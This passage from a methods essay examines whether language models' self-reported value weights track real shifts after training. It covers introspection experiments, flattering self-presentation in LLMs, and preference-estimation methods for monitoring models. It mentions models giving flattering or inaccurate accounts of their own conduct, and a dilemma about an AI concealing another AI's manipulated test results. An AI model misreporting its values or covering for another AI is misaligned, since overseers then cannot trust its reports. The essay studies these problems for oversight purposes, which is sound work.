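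All five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the intended weights, with correlations of about .9 between those weights and the ones fitted to their choices. Only the largest model began to report its new weights with any accuracy. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report high weights where their choices showed low ones, which made the correlations negative.

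In that model, the choices changed well before the reports did. At an early checkpoint, the intended and fitted weights correlated at .82, but the reported and fitted weights correlated at only about .25. At a checkpoint three times as far into training, the figures were .92 and .83. A tester who asked the model for its weights at the early checkpoint would have missed most of the change in its choices. The .83 is also a favourable case, because the researchers tried 15 training set-ups and kept the one that did best on choices and reports together.

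Gemma-4's reports did not catch up in this way. Its reporting accuracy either rose together with its choice accuracy or stayed low throughout. Of the 15 set-ups tried, only some with the 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and good reports. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason before answering, the early collapse in accuracy largely disappeared, though they tested this on only one training run.

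How accurately a model reports its new weights seems to depend on where it stores them. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 40 layers and reported poorly after training on all of them. When the researchers allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers to change, its reports became much more accurate. Allowing only later layers to change never had this effect. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing machinery for producing descriptions to use.

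They also estimated which parts of the newly trained weights affected the choices and which affected the reports. In 32 models that reported accurately, the two patterns had an average similarity of .34, compared with .08 in 32 matched models that reported badly. This suggests that accurate reports and choices tend to draw on the same stored information. The ranges for the two groups overlapped, so the measure cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

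Neither study tested a frontier model from 2026. The replication does show that GPT-4o's result wasn't limited to one company's models. It also shows that two updates with nearly the same effect on choices can have very different effects on reports.

### How well people report their own weights

Psychologists first asked this question about people. In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared the weights people said they used with weights fitted to their judgements, and concluded that the stated weights were usually inaccurate. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson drew on this conclusion in an influential argument that people have little insight into their own thinking. They argued that even clinicians and stockbrokers who gave accurate weights might only be remembering rules from their training.

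John and Edwards removed that possibility by teaching people weights without stating any rules. Nine students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and saw the true price after each guess. The true price was a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights of 200 for cut, 50 for colour, 100 for clarity and 400 for carat weight, plus a constant and some noise. The students then ranked the attributes and said how many times more important one was than another.

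The stated weights did well on the researchers' measure, with a median correlation of .94. Weights fitted to the students' price estimates reached .97. But the measure correlates the diamond prices that two sets of weights would produce, and those prices can agree closely even when the weights differ. Equal weights scored .76, and carat weight alone scored .86. If the attributes are unrelated and equally variable, someone who stated weights of 200, 200, 200 and 400 would score about .94, despite doubling the weight on clarity and quadrupling the weight on colour. A tester looking for a shift in one weight should compare the weights themselves.

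Three of the nine students wrongly ranked cut as the most important attribute, although their price estimates showed that they had learned the pricing rule reasonably well. They may have been repeating what people say about real diamonds. An assistant could make a similar mistake by reporting what assistants are supposed to care about.

In a second experiment with eight students, John and Edwards correlated some of the attributes. With one strong positive correlation, all the methods of asking did well, including trading off and pricing out. With two strong negative correlations, two of the four students never learned the rule properly, and no method was consistently best. Swing-type questions had no clear advantage here, but each attribute ran from 0 to 10, so the simpler questions didn't have the problem of an unknown range.

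Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people had better insight into their own choices than the older literature had suggested. Participants made 100 choices between options that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes to rent, and .57 in a study of films. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were .75, .82 and .52. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted .44 for the homes.

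The older studies may have underestimated how accurately people report their weights, because they assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes. Only 40% of these participants did that. The others took shortcuts, such as counting the attributes on which each option was better. If a researcher fits the wrong kind of rule to someone's choices, an accurate report can look mistaken. A language model may also use shortcuts, so a tester should check that the fitted rule predicts the model's choices before concluding that its report is wrong.

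Morris and colleagues also tested whether observers could estimate a participant's weights as accurately as the participant could. They showed other people the participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by .17 for homes and .25 for films. The participants seem to have known something about themselves that their choices did not reveal to others, though memories of earlier choices could account for some of this advantage. Language models showed no such advantage in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, where a separate model read their records better than they did.

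Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations of about .75 with the .80 found in people. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human figure is an average over individuals, while the models' figure pools the weights of all the agents. Morris and colleagues also pooled everyone's weights, which is closer to the method used for the models, and found standardised slopes of .65 and .74 for homes and .52 for films. By that measure, people were about as accurate as the models were either before or after practice, depending on the task.

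### What a correlation means in points

A correlation of .54 may sound respectable, but it leaves a lot of room for error in any one weight. Weights spread evenly from −100 to 100 have a standard deviation of 200/√12, or about 58 points. If someone uses the reports to predict the actual weights as well as a straight line allows, the typical error that remains is

typical error = 58 × √(1 − r²).

| Correlation (r) | Variation accounted for | Typical error in points |
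|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 57 |
| .54 | 29% | 49 |
| .75 | 56% | 38 |
| .90 | 81% | 25 |
| .99 | 98% | 8 |

With a correlation of .54, the typical error is only about 9 points smaller than if the tester ignored the report and guessed zero for every weight. Practice at reporting reduces the error to about 38 points. In the running example, the weight shifts by 20 points, from 75 to 95, so one report from the updated assistant could not show which of the two weights it had.

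Some of this error may not come from the reports. The researchers estimated each agent's actual weights from only 50 choices, and noise in those estimates also lowers the correlation. On the other hand, a correlation ignores errors of scale, so a model that reported half of every weight would still score a perfect 1.

### Why an inaccurate report can still register a change

A constant bias drops out of a before-and-after comparison, so how well a report registers a change depends on how much of its error is constant. Each report has three parts:

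report = actual weight + constant error + noise.

Subtracting the weight a model reports before an update from the weight it reports afterward cancels any constant error, leaving the shift plus the difference in noise between the two reports. If the typical error of 49 points were entirely constant, the result would equal the 20-point shift exactly.

If all 49 points were noise instead, the difference between two reports would have a typical error of 49 × √2, or about 69 points, which is too large to detect the shift. A correlation of .54 is compatible with both cases because the correlation depends only on the total error. A tester can estimate the noise by asking an unchanged model twice. If the averaged reports have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two of them has a typical error of about 7 points, and a shift of 20 points should be visible.

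Subtracting one report from another removes a constant error but not an error of scale. If a model reports half of every weight, a rise from 75 to 95 appears as a rise from 37.5 to 47.5, which is half the true shift. A tester can still see the direction of the shift, but to work out its size, they need to know how much the report changes when the weight changes by a known amount.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee sensitivity either. If a model accurately reports weights of 100, 75, −40, 10 and −80, and repeats that report after an update raises the 75 to 95, the correlation between reported and actual weights is still .995, because the four unchanged weights mostly determine it.

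The experiment with fictional agents contains one crude before-and-after comparison. GPT-4o's reports were almost unrelated to the new weights before training and correlated with them at .54 afterwards, so training changed the reports in the right direction. But training replaced all the weights at once. If the original weights were also spread evenly over the scale, each moved by 67 points on average, more than three times the shift in the running example. Finding the smallest shift that shows up in the reports would require a series of smaller, known changes.

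### Why the findings on self-reports seem to conflict

Models in these experiments reported their weights with moderate accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar, however, found that models' descriptions of their own conduct were hardly better than chance and mostly generic. The two sets of experiments measured different things, so both findings can be right.

The fictional agents' weights were new and arbitrary, and the models learned them from thousands of consistent examples. An assistant's tendency to flatter or break rules, by contrast, comes from its training as a whole, and may not exist in the model as a single quantity it could report. The models also had no reason to present Macbeth's taste in ceilings favourably, whereas an honest answer about lying or blackmail would look bad.

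The reporting question was also easier because it listed the five attributes that determined the choice and asked only how much each one counted. To predict how often it would misbehave in a situation, a model first has to identify which features of the situation affect its behaviour. But asking about a trade-off doesn't seem to be enough to get accurate answers, since the models also did poorly when Blandfort and Pawar asked how often they would put one value ahead of another.

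The studies also ruled out general knowledge as the source of accurate reports in different ways. General knowledge can't help a model report weights that were chosen at random. For ordinary conduct, researchers have to compare a model's answers about itself with its answers about AI agents in general, or with other models' behaviour. The reports about agents like Jean Valjean, whose preferences were not random, lacked such a comparison, so their accuracy before practice (.46 and .40) could have come from common sense. Atkinson and colleagues also found that most of their models reported better than chance before any preference training, and they offer the same explanation.

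Improvement with practice is harder to interpret. The models may have become better at drawing on their own weights, or better at turning common sense into numbers on this particular scale. To test this, one could give a second model the same practice and ask it to report the first model's weights. If it did just as well, the improvement would not be evidence that the first model had become better at drawing on its own weights.

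A model's accurate report of random weights might come from the weights as the model uses them, or from a separate description of the agent's preferences stored during training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the experiment had strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but point out that it doesn't rule out stored self-knowledge. In other experiments that seemed to show introspection, they found that simple classifiers with access only to the input could match the models' performance.

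The distinction matters to a tester because a stored description can go out of date. An update might change both the weights and the description, or only the weights. Atkinson and colleagues found overlap between the parts used for choosing and reporting, which makes a wholly separate description less likely in the models that reported accurately. In the models that reported badly, choices changed but the reports did not describe the change accurately.

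An ordinary update to an assistant falls somewhere between these experiments. Like the training on fictional agents, it is recent and may consist of many consistent examples. But it changes the assistant's own conduct, and when asked about that, the assistant may draw on general knowledge or give a flattering answer instead of a real report. If the question asks for a number within a stated range, the assistant can at least express a 20-point shift, which it can't do by ranking candour and feelings. However, an unchanged number after an update is weak evidence that the weight stayed the same, because Qwen3's choices changed substantially while its reports were still mostly wrong.

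## Asking the model to compare descriptions of itself

A tester can also ask the assistant which of two descriptions fits it better. "I point out the faults in a story" and "I avoid hurting the writer" may both fit very well, but the assistant can still pick the better fit and rate the difference. This is also a self-report, because the assistant is describing itself rather than answering a user.

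Ratings can hide a priority when both values sound good. Suppose the assistant rates candour and feelings from 1 to 7, and each rating is the value's weight plus 6 points for how good the value sounds, up to the maximum of 7:

| | Candour | Feelings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the update | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight after the update | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Rating before the update | 7 | 7 | 0 |
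| Rating after the update | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Both values get the 6 points, so these cancel in a direct comparison, and the answer can still reflect the difference of 0.5 before the update and 0.1 after it. If candour sounded better than kindness by 1 point, the differences would be 1.5 and 1.1, and the fall would still be 0.4. The assistant needs a way to express how strongly it favours one value, because if it can only answer "candour", it may well give that answer both times.

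People also tend to rate most things as important, which Soutar (2021) lists as a drawback of rating scales. But he counts it as an advantage that ratings don't force people to distinguish between values. Someone who cares equally about two values can give them the same rating, whereas a ranking makes them invent a difference. A comparison question should therefore allow the answer "about the same".

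### Ranking values and picking the best and worst

Survey researchers have usually measured values by ranking. *The measurement of values in surveys*, by Alwin and Krosnick, compared ranking with rating using the 1980 General Social Survey, which asked Americans what qualities they want in children. Averaged over all respondents, the two formats put the qualities in a similar order, but they produced different correlations between the qualities. *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, by Krosnick and Alwin, tried to explain this difference.

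Rating and ranking can each distort these correlations. If some people rate everything highly and others give lower ratings throughout, the ratings of any two values will tend to rise and fall together, even if the values compete. Ranking removes that effect, but moving one value up has to move another down, which makes values look more opposed than they are. Researchers still disagree about which format is better. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) reported evidence that ratings are more valid.

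People also often struggle to rank more than seven items, and their rankings of long lists tend to change when they repeat the task (*Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method*). In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1988, the respondent picks the most and least important values from a small set, then does the same with other small sets. The two picks give the full order of a set of three values. They give the order of five of the six pairs in a set of four, and seven of the ten pairs in a set of five. A value's score is usually the number of times it was picked as most important minus the number of times it was picked as least important.

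A tester could adapt an existing questionnaire of this kind. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues) introduced one for the 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Some evidence suggests that the format distinguishes people better than ratings do. In a series of studies across four countries, *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures* (Lee, Soutar and colleagues) found more significant correlations between people's values and what they wanted from a holiday with best-worst scaling than with ratings. However, this doesn't show that the format is better at registering a change in one respondent.

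In the running example, best-worst scaling helps only if the assistant's picks vary with the wording or the set of values. It may then pick feelings as most important more often after the update. If it always puts candour first and feelings second, the scores will stay the same, just as a ranking would.

### Pairs of statements that sound equally good

Asking for a comparison doesn't by itself prevent flattering answers, because one of the two options may sound better. In an experiment described in a Brunswik Society newsletter, Tomassetti, Dalal and Kaplan asked people at a university about six features of a job, such as pay and autonomy. Each person was told to give socially desirable answers in one session and given a different instruction, such as to be honest, in another session a week before or after. The instruction to give socially desirable answers slanted people's ratings, rankings,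 forced choices and divisions of points. It didn't produce the same slant in the weights that the researchers inferred from people's reactions to 64 whole job descriptions.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried to solve the problem by pairing statements that sound equally good. They started with 98 statements from a personality questionnaire that covers the "Big Five" traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement's desirability 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. As a check, both models also rated 100 trait words, and each model's ratings correlated at .95 with people's ratings.

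An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements, with the two statements in each pair describing different traits. It made the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible. That difference was 0.18 points, and the average was 0.03. One pair sets "Respect others" against "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another sets "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) against "Dislike myself" (1.02). The models compared each pair on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate). They also rated the same 60 statements one at a time, from 1 to 7.

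The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played the same 50 invented personas. The researchers drew the personas' trait levels at random and described them in the prompt using adjectives qualified by words such as "extremely" or "a bit". Each model answered as each persona twice, once instructed to be as honest as possible and once instructed to give a really good impression.

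The effect size was the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. A positive number meant the scores moved in the desirable direction.

| | Rating single statements | Graded comparison of matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Direction of the change | Desirable for all five traits in all nine models | Often close to no change |
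| Effect size, averaged over traits | Above 0.5 for most models | Typically 0.5 or below |
| Correlation with the persona's real profile, under honest instructions | Often higher | At least .50 for most models |

If the changes are roughly normally distributed, an effect size of 0.5 means that about 69% of personas' scores moved in the desirable direction. At 0.2, which Okada and colleagues treat as negligible, the figure is 58%. Effect size depends on how consistent a change is as well as how large, so a tiny change that occurs in almost every persona can have a larger effect size than a big change that varies a lot from persona to persona.

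Graded comparison reduced the effect size for every model, especially those that had slanted their ratings most. Some models still gave noticeably flattering answers, and larger models weren't consistently better or worse than smaller ones.

However, the comparison format gave a less accurate picture of the persona. Correlations of .70 and .50 leave typical errors of 71% and 87% of a trait's standard deviation across personas. Some of this loss of accuracy may have occurred because the comparison format collected half as many answers. Okada and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with equal numbers.

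These results bear only indirectly on what a model can report about its own values. The experiment measured personality traits, and the prompt described the persona the model was to adopt. A high correlation therefore shows that the format can convey information the model has just read, not that the model knows anything about itself. The questionnaire is also open to doubt. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of Big Five tests to characterise language models. But the experiment shows that the same model can give much less flattering answers when the options are equally attractive.

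Other studies also suggest that comparison suits language models. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues gave six models a personality test in both formats, and the forced-choice version was less sensitive to temperature and distinguished the models better. When Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict their own conduct, paired comparison was the best of the methods that used only descriptions.

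### Scores that always add up to the same total

The obvious way to score comparisons is to count how often each value wins. This can make values appear to change when they haven't, because every win for one value is a loss for another.

Suppose the assistant also has a weight of 1.2 on brevity, and the tester asks it 100 times about each pair of values. If the chance that one value wins is σ of the difference between the two weights, the expected results are:

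| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Candour beats feelings | 62 | 52 |
| Candour beats brevity | 69 | 69 |
| Feelings beats brevity | 57 | 67 |
| **Total wins for candour** | 131 | 121 |
| **Total wins for feelings** | 95 | 115 |
| **Total wins for brevity** | 74 | 64 |

Only the weight on feelings has changed, but the totals make it look as if the assistant now gives less weight to candour and brevity. The three totals always add up to 300, so if one rises, at least one other must fall. Best-worst scores have the same problem, since they always add up to zero. So do standard Elo ratings, a chess scoring system that researchers also use to rank a model's preferred traits, because the winner gains the points the loser loses.

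Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They also distort the correlations between values. If the scores for k values have equal variance and each respondent's scores add up to the same total, the average correlation between values must be −1/(k − 1), or −0.5 for three values, whatever the respondents are like.

Analysing each pair separately avoids the false fall in candour. The logarithm of a pair's odds estimates the difference between the two weights. For candour and brevity, the log odds are ln(69/31), or 0.80, both before and after the update. For candour and feelings, they drop from ln(62/38), or 0.49, to ln(52/48), or 0.08. Feelings also gains about 0.4 on brevity, so it rose by about 0.4 relative to both others.

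Even so, the differences can't show whether the weight on feelings rose by 0.4 or both other weights fell by 0.4. If all three weights rose by 0.4, none of the results would change. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a fixed reference point outside the comparisons, or a model that gets information about the weights' levels from the statements.

### How Thurstonian models estimate levels

Thurstonian item response models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, take the second approach. They assume that each statement has a utility for the respondent, which here means how well it fits, and that the answer depends on the difference between the two utilities. In the version that Okada and colleagues used, the difference for a pair is

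d = (a_R × θ_R − a_L × θ_L) / √2.

Here θ_R and θ_L are the respondent's levels on the traits that the right and left statements measure. The number a measures how strongly a statement reflects its trait, and it is negative if agreeing with the statement indicates a low level. The probability of an answer of k or higher on the seven-point scale is σ(d − κ_k), where κ_k is the threshold for that answer. Each pair has six thresholds, one between each answer and the next.

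The estimated levels don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a_R and a_L are both 1, raising both traits by the same amount leaves d unchanged, as in the example with counts. But if a_R is 2 and a_L is 1, raising both traits by 1 adds 1/√2, or about 0.7, to d. By combining many pairs of unequal strength, the model can estimate how high each trait is, as well as how far apart they are.

This works only if several assumptions hold. Each statement has to measure one trait and reflect it equally strongly for every respondent. If an update changes how the assistant understands "I soften criticism", the statistical model may count the new answers as a change in values. Okada and colleagues also assume that trait levels across all the questionnaires follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helps fix the scale.

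The method also needs many different respondents to estimate the strength of each statement. Okada and colleagues had nine models answer as 50 personas under two instructions, which produced up to 900 completed questionnaires per format. A tester with one assistant has only two respondents, the versions before and after the update, so the tester would first have to estimate the strengths with other models or personas and then keep them fixed.

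Matching the statements in each pair for desirability makes trait levels harder to estimate. In all 30 of Okada and colleagues' pairs, both statements point to the desirable end of their traits or both point to the undesirable end. If two traits both move in the desirable direction by 1, and the statements have strengths of 1.2 and 1.0, d changes by only 0.2/√2, or 0.14. If only the trait with the stronger statement moves, d changes by 0.85. An instruction to make a good impression pushes all five traits in the desirable direction, which is the kind of change this format is worst at detecting. The small effect sizes therefore don't measure how strongly the instruction affected the models' self-presentation.

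This is mostly an advantage when measuring priorities, which are about how values compare. But if an update made the assistant care more about every value by a similar amount, matched pairs would show little change.

### Picking out one's own policy

People may recognise how they make decisions even when they can't describe it well. Researchers fit weights to a person's decisions and call those weights the person's policy. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) tested self-insight with the recognition method, in which a person tries to pick out their own policy from an array that includes other people's. People who state their weights inaccurately can sometimes do this.

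Memory of an earlier statement might explain some successes, but *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports results that count against memory as the main explanation. In the study, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising policies they had stated than policies the researchers had fitted to their decisions. If they had mainly been remembering their statements, the stated policies should have been easier to recognise. However, equal success could also mean that they were equally bad at recognising both.

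Recognising a policy among other people's may require only rough self-knowledge. If someone chose flats by rent alone and everyone else cared about location, that person's policy would be easy to find. A tester looking for a small shift needs an array in which the policies differ by a chosen amount. For the running example, five policies could differ by 20 points in how much feelings count when candour counts for 100:

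| Weight on feelings (candour = 100) | Candid answers in 100 cases with equal stakes | Feelings stake at the switch point (candour stake = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 71 | 1.82 |
| 75 (before the update) | 62 | 1.33 |
| 95 (after the update) | 52 | 1.05 |
| 115 | 43 | 0.87 |
| 135 | 33 | 0.74 |

The tester would turn each row into a short description with concrete stakes, such as months of pointless submissions and days of hurt. They would show all five to the assistant in a fresh conversation, ask which one describes it best, and repeat this many times with the descriptions in a different order each time. An assistant that recognised its policy would mostly pick 75 before the update and 95 after. Random picking would be right 20% of the time. To find the method's resolution, the tester could reduce the gaps to 10 points and then to 5, until the picks before and after the update no longer differed.

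An assistant could also pick the right description for the wrong reason. An assistant that always chose the most moderate option would look accurate after the update, because 95 is in the middle of this array. The tester can check for this with a second array from 35 to 115, which puts 75 in the middle. The tester should also ask the assistant which policy a typical AI assistant would have, in case the update changed only its general idea of assistants.

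A graded comparison can make the same test more sensitive. The tester shows the assistant only the descriptions for 75 and 95 and asks which is truer, and by how much. The assistant doesn't have to turn its weights into numbers, which may be partly why they are hard to state.

Recognition may not work as well for language models as it sometimes does for people. Someone who has just made a series of decisions can remember some of them when looking at the array. A model in a fresh conversation has no such memories and can rely only on what it learned in training.

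### When rating and choosing use different weights

If the assistant picks the description for a weight of 75 but its choices fit a weight of 95, its report may still be accurate. It may weigh feelings differently when it assesses a situation than when it has to act.

Research on clinicians provides some evidence that this can happen. In the same Brunswik Society newsletter, Jason Beckstead summarises work on clinicians who judge a patient's risk on a scale and make a yes-or-no decision about treatment. He fitted one set of weights to the judgements and another to the decisions, using the same patient profiles. Clinicians differed in how closely their two sets of weights matched, which partly explained why some clinicians' decisions followed their risk judgements more closely than others'. The consistency of each kind of response and the threshold at which a clinician decided to act also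 mattered.

A mismatch can also come from the measurements. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares two attempts to recover a person's policy, one from their judgements and one from their description of it. Either attempt can go wrong. A questionnaire that asks for a fixed weight on every attribute may force people to misdescribe themselves if they look at some attributes only in certain cases.

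To check whether a mismatch arises because the assistant uses different weights for rating and choosing, a tester can run the same cases in two sets of conversations. In one set the assistant rates how suitable the candid answer would be, from 0 to 100, and in the other it chooses between the candid and the gentle answer. If the ratings fit a weight on feelings of 75 and the choices fit 95, a self-report of 75 accurately describes how the assistant rates answers. If both fit 95, different weights can't explain the mismatch. It also helps to ask about choosing from the start, for example "When you have to choose between these two replies, which description fits you better?"

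Different weights can excuse the assistant without making its self-report useful. If an update changes how the assistant treats nervous writers but not its ratings, its description of itself may stay the same and still be true of the ratings. A developer using that description to monitor the assistant's conduct would miss the shift.

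## Estimating weights from forced choices across contexts

A tester can estimate the assistant's weights from many forced choices instead of asking it to describe itself. Plunkett and colleagues did this to check their models' reports. The method works even if the assistant has no access to its own weights, but the estimates depend on which dilemmas the tester uses and how they analyse the choices.

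### From dilemmas to weights

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write dilemmas that set the values against each other, such as a choice between a candid and a gentle reply to a weak short story.
2. Vary the stakes independently. The user might plan to spend 6, 12, 18 or 24 months submitting the story, and harsh feedback might upset them for half a week, one week, a week and a half or two weeks. If a stake of 1 means a year of submissions or a week of hurt, each stake takes the values 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which makes 16 combinations.
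3. Present each dilemma in both orders, so that the candid reply is option A in one version and option B in the other.
4. Ask each version several times in fresh conversations, at a temperature above 0 so that the answers can vary.
5. Fit a statistical model to the choices.

The second step is easy to get wrong because serious situations tend to raise both stakes together. If the two stakes are always equal, the choices depend only on the difference between the weights. An assistant with weights of 2.0 and 1.5 would give the candid answer exactly as often as one with weights of 5.0 and 4.5.

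Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a similar procedure on 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each prompt ten times. From the answers, they estimated an average utility and a variance for each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Critics still question how coherent such preferences are.

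When a model had no clear preference, the order of the options had a large effect on its choice. In these cases, GPT-4o often picked "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders produced utilities that predicted other choices better.

Averaging makes a small shift harder to detect. Suppose the assistant leans towards option A by 2 on the logistic scale. With equal stakes of 1, it gives the candid answer 92% of the time when that is option A and 18% when it is option B, an average of 55%. After the update, these rates fall to 89% and 13%, an average of 51%. The average therefore falls by 4 percentage points, whereas without the lean the rate would fall by 10, from 62% to 52%.

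Adding a term for position to the fitted model avoids this loss, as long as the lean is the same in every dilemma. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, included such a term when they tested 20 models on choices between tasks. In six models on one set of tasks and seven on another, the lean was strong enough that, when two options were equally attractive, the model would pick the one in the favoured position at least 76% of the time. A single term will not capture a lean that appears only when a model is nearly indifferent, so the tester should also directly compare the model's choices under the two orders.

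### What the different scores measure

A win rate is how often one value beats another, and it depends on the stakes in the dilemmas as well as the weights. Before the update, the assistant gives the candid answer 62% of the time when both stakes are 1, but it would do so only 27% of the time if the feelings stake were 2. Candour would rank first in one test and second in the other, with no change in the assistant. Win rates therefore rank the values for a particular set of dilemmas, but they don't show how much a unit of each stake counts.

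A Bradley-Terry model turns wins and losses into a strength, θ, for each value:

P(value i beats value j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Differences in strength have a definite size, unlike differences in rank. They also account for some values facing stronger opponents than others. Multiplying a difference by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. When both stakes are 1, candour leads feelings by 0.5 before the update (87 Elo points) and 0.1 afterwards (17 points). But a strength still combines a value's weight with the particular stakes in the dilemmas.

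To separate them, the tester needs a logistic regression that includes the stakes, such as the model in the running example. It estimates a weight per unit of each stake and a constant for the standing lean. The tester can then predict choices at untested stakes, provided each stake counts in proportion to its size. But two weeks of hurt may not count twice as much as one. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility closely followed the logarithm of quantities such as numbers of lives, so it is worth trying both a linear and a logarithmic form.

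Most published work on values reports only their strengths or ranks. For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt promising trials for terminal patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each option, using 16 categories such as truthfulness, privacy and care. Two people checked a sample of 150 and rated the match between values and options 4.25 out of 5 on average. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind it, then used Elo ratings to rank the values for more than 20 models.

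They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values was more important, using 1,200 questions. The resulting rankings hardly resembled those from the dilemmas, with rank correlations of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers but first in their dilemma choices. This is good evidence against using a stated ranking to predict choices in these dilemmas. It's weaker evidence that the models misreported their weights, because the direct questions didn't specify any stakes, and the stakes in the dilemmas may have been higher for privacy than for, say, creativity.

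### Strengths for thousands of values

Tim Hua and colleagues, in an interim post on the AI Alignment Forum, fitted Bradley-Terry models to a much longer list of 3,302 values. They used a public dataset of 43,960 questions, each of which gives a model the chance to express two of these values. A grading model scores how strongly the answer expresses each of the two. Many questions nudge the model towards one of them, so the researchers added a term to account for this.

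They repeatedly fitted the model to 90% of the data and predicted the winners in the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy can be low even if the strengths are right, because the choices themselves are uncertain. In the running example, someone who knew the assistant's exact weights could predict its answer at equal stakes only 62% of the time. Low accuracy may also come from noisy estimates, as each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, or from priorities that depend on the situation, which a Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for.

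Their results also show that ranks can hide large differences in how strongly models favor one value over another. GPT-4.1-mini ranked "dramatic craft" 6th and "narrative restraint" 568th, and Grok-4 ranked them 12th and 986th. The gap in strength between the two values was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4, which implies that dramatic craft wins 85% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and almost always for Grok-4.

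Hua and colleagues tested 20 pairs of values in longer conversations, and the strengths predicted better than chance which value a model would express more strongly. The predictions were least accurate for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because the gaps in strength between its values were smaller. A small shift in priorities is by definition a change in a small gap, so the method has the least support in the range where a tester most needs it to work.

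### Which dilemmas are worth asking

One answer can say a lot or almost nothing about a weight, depending on the dilemma. If the weight on feelings changes by a small amount δ, the probability of a candid answer, p, changes by about f × p(1 − p) × δ. The random variation in a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the square of the first by the second, and leaving out δ², gives the information in one choice:

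information about F = p(1 − p) × f².

| Candour stake | Feelings stake | Candid answers before the update | p(1 − p) | Information about F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

One answer to the last dilemma gives as much information as about four answers to a dilemma with both stakes at 1, or more than 100 answers to the dilemma in the second row. The most useful dilemmas have a large feelings stake and a candour stake large enough to nearly balance it. Raising both stakes further would help in theory, but a small error in the tester's guess about the weights would then make the dilemma lopsided. Extreme stories may also bring in other considerations, such as concern for the user's safety.

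The tester doesn't know in advance which dilemmas are close to even. Mazeika and colleagues solved this by working in rounds. They first asked about random pairs of outcomes and estimated each outcome's utility. They then asked about pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and estimated the utilities again. The resulting estimates predicted preferences more accurately than estimates from the same number of random questions.

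However, the set should not contain only near-even dilemmas. If the candour stake is always 0.75 times the feelings stake, the tester can learn from the choices whether 0.75C is larger than F, but not the size of either weight. The tester also cannot distinguish a heavier weight on feelings from a new lean towards gentleness. Adding a few dilemmas further from balance solves both problems. The tester should choose the set using the old version of the assistant, allow for a shift in either direction, and then give the same set to the new version.

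### Why many choices barely depend on the exact weights

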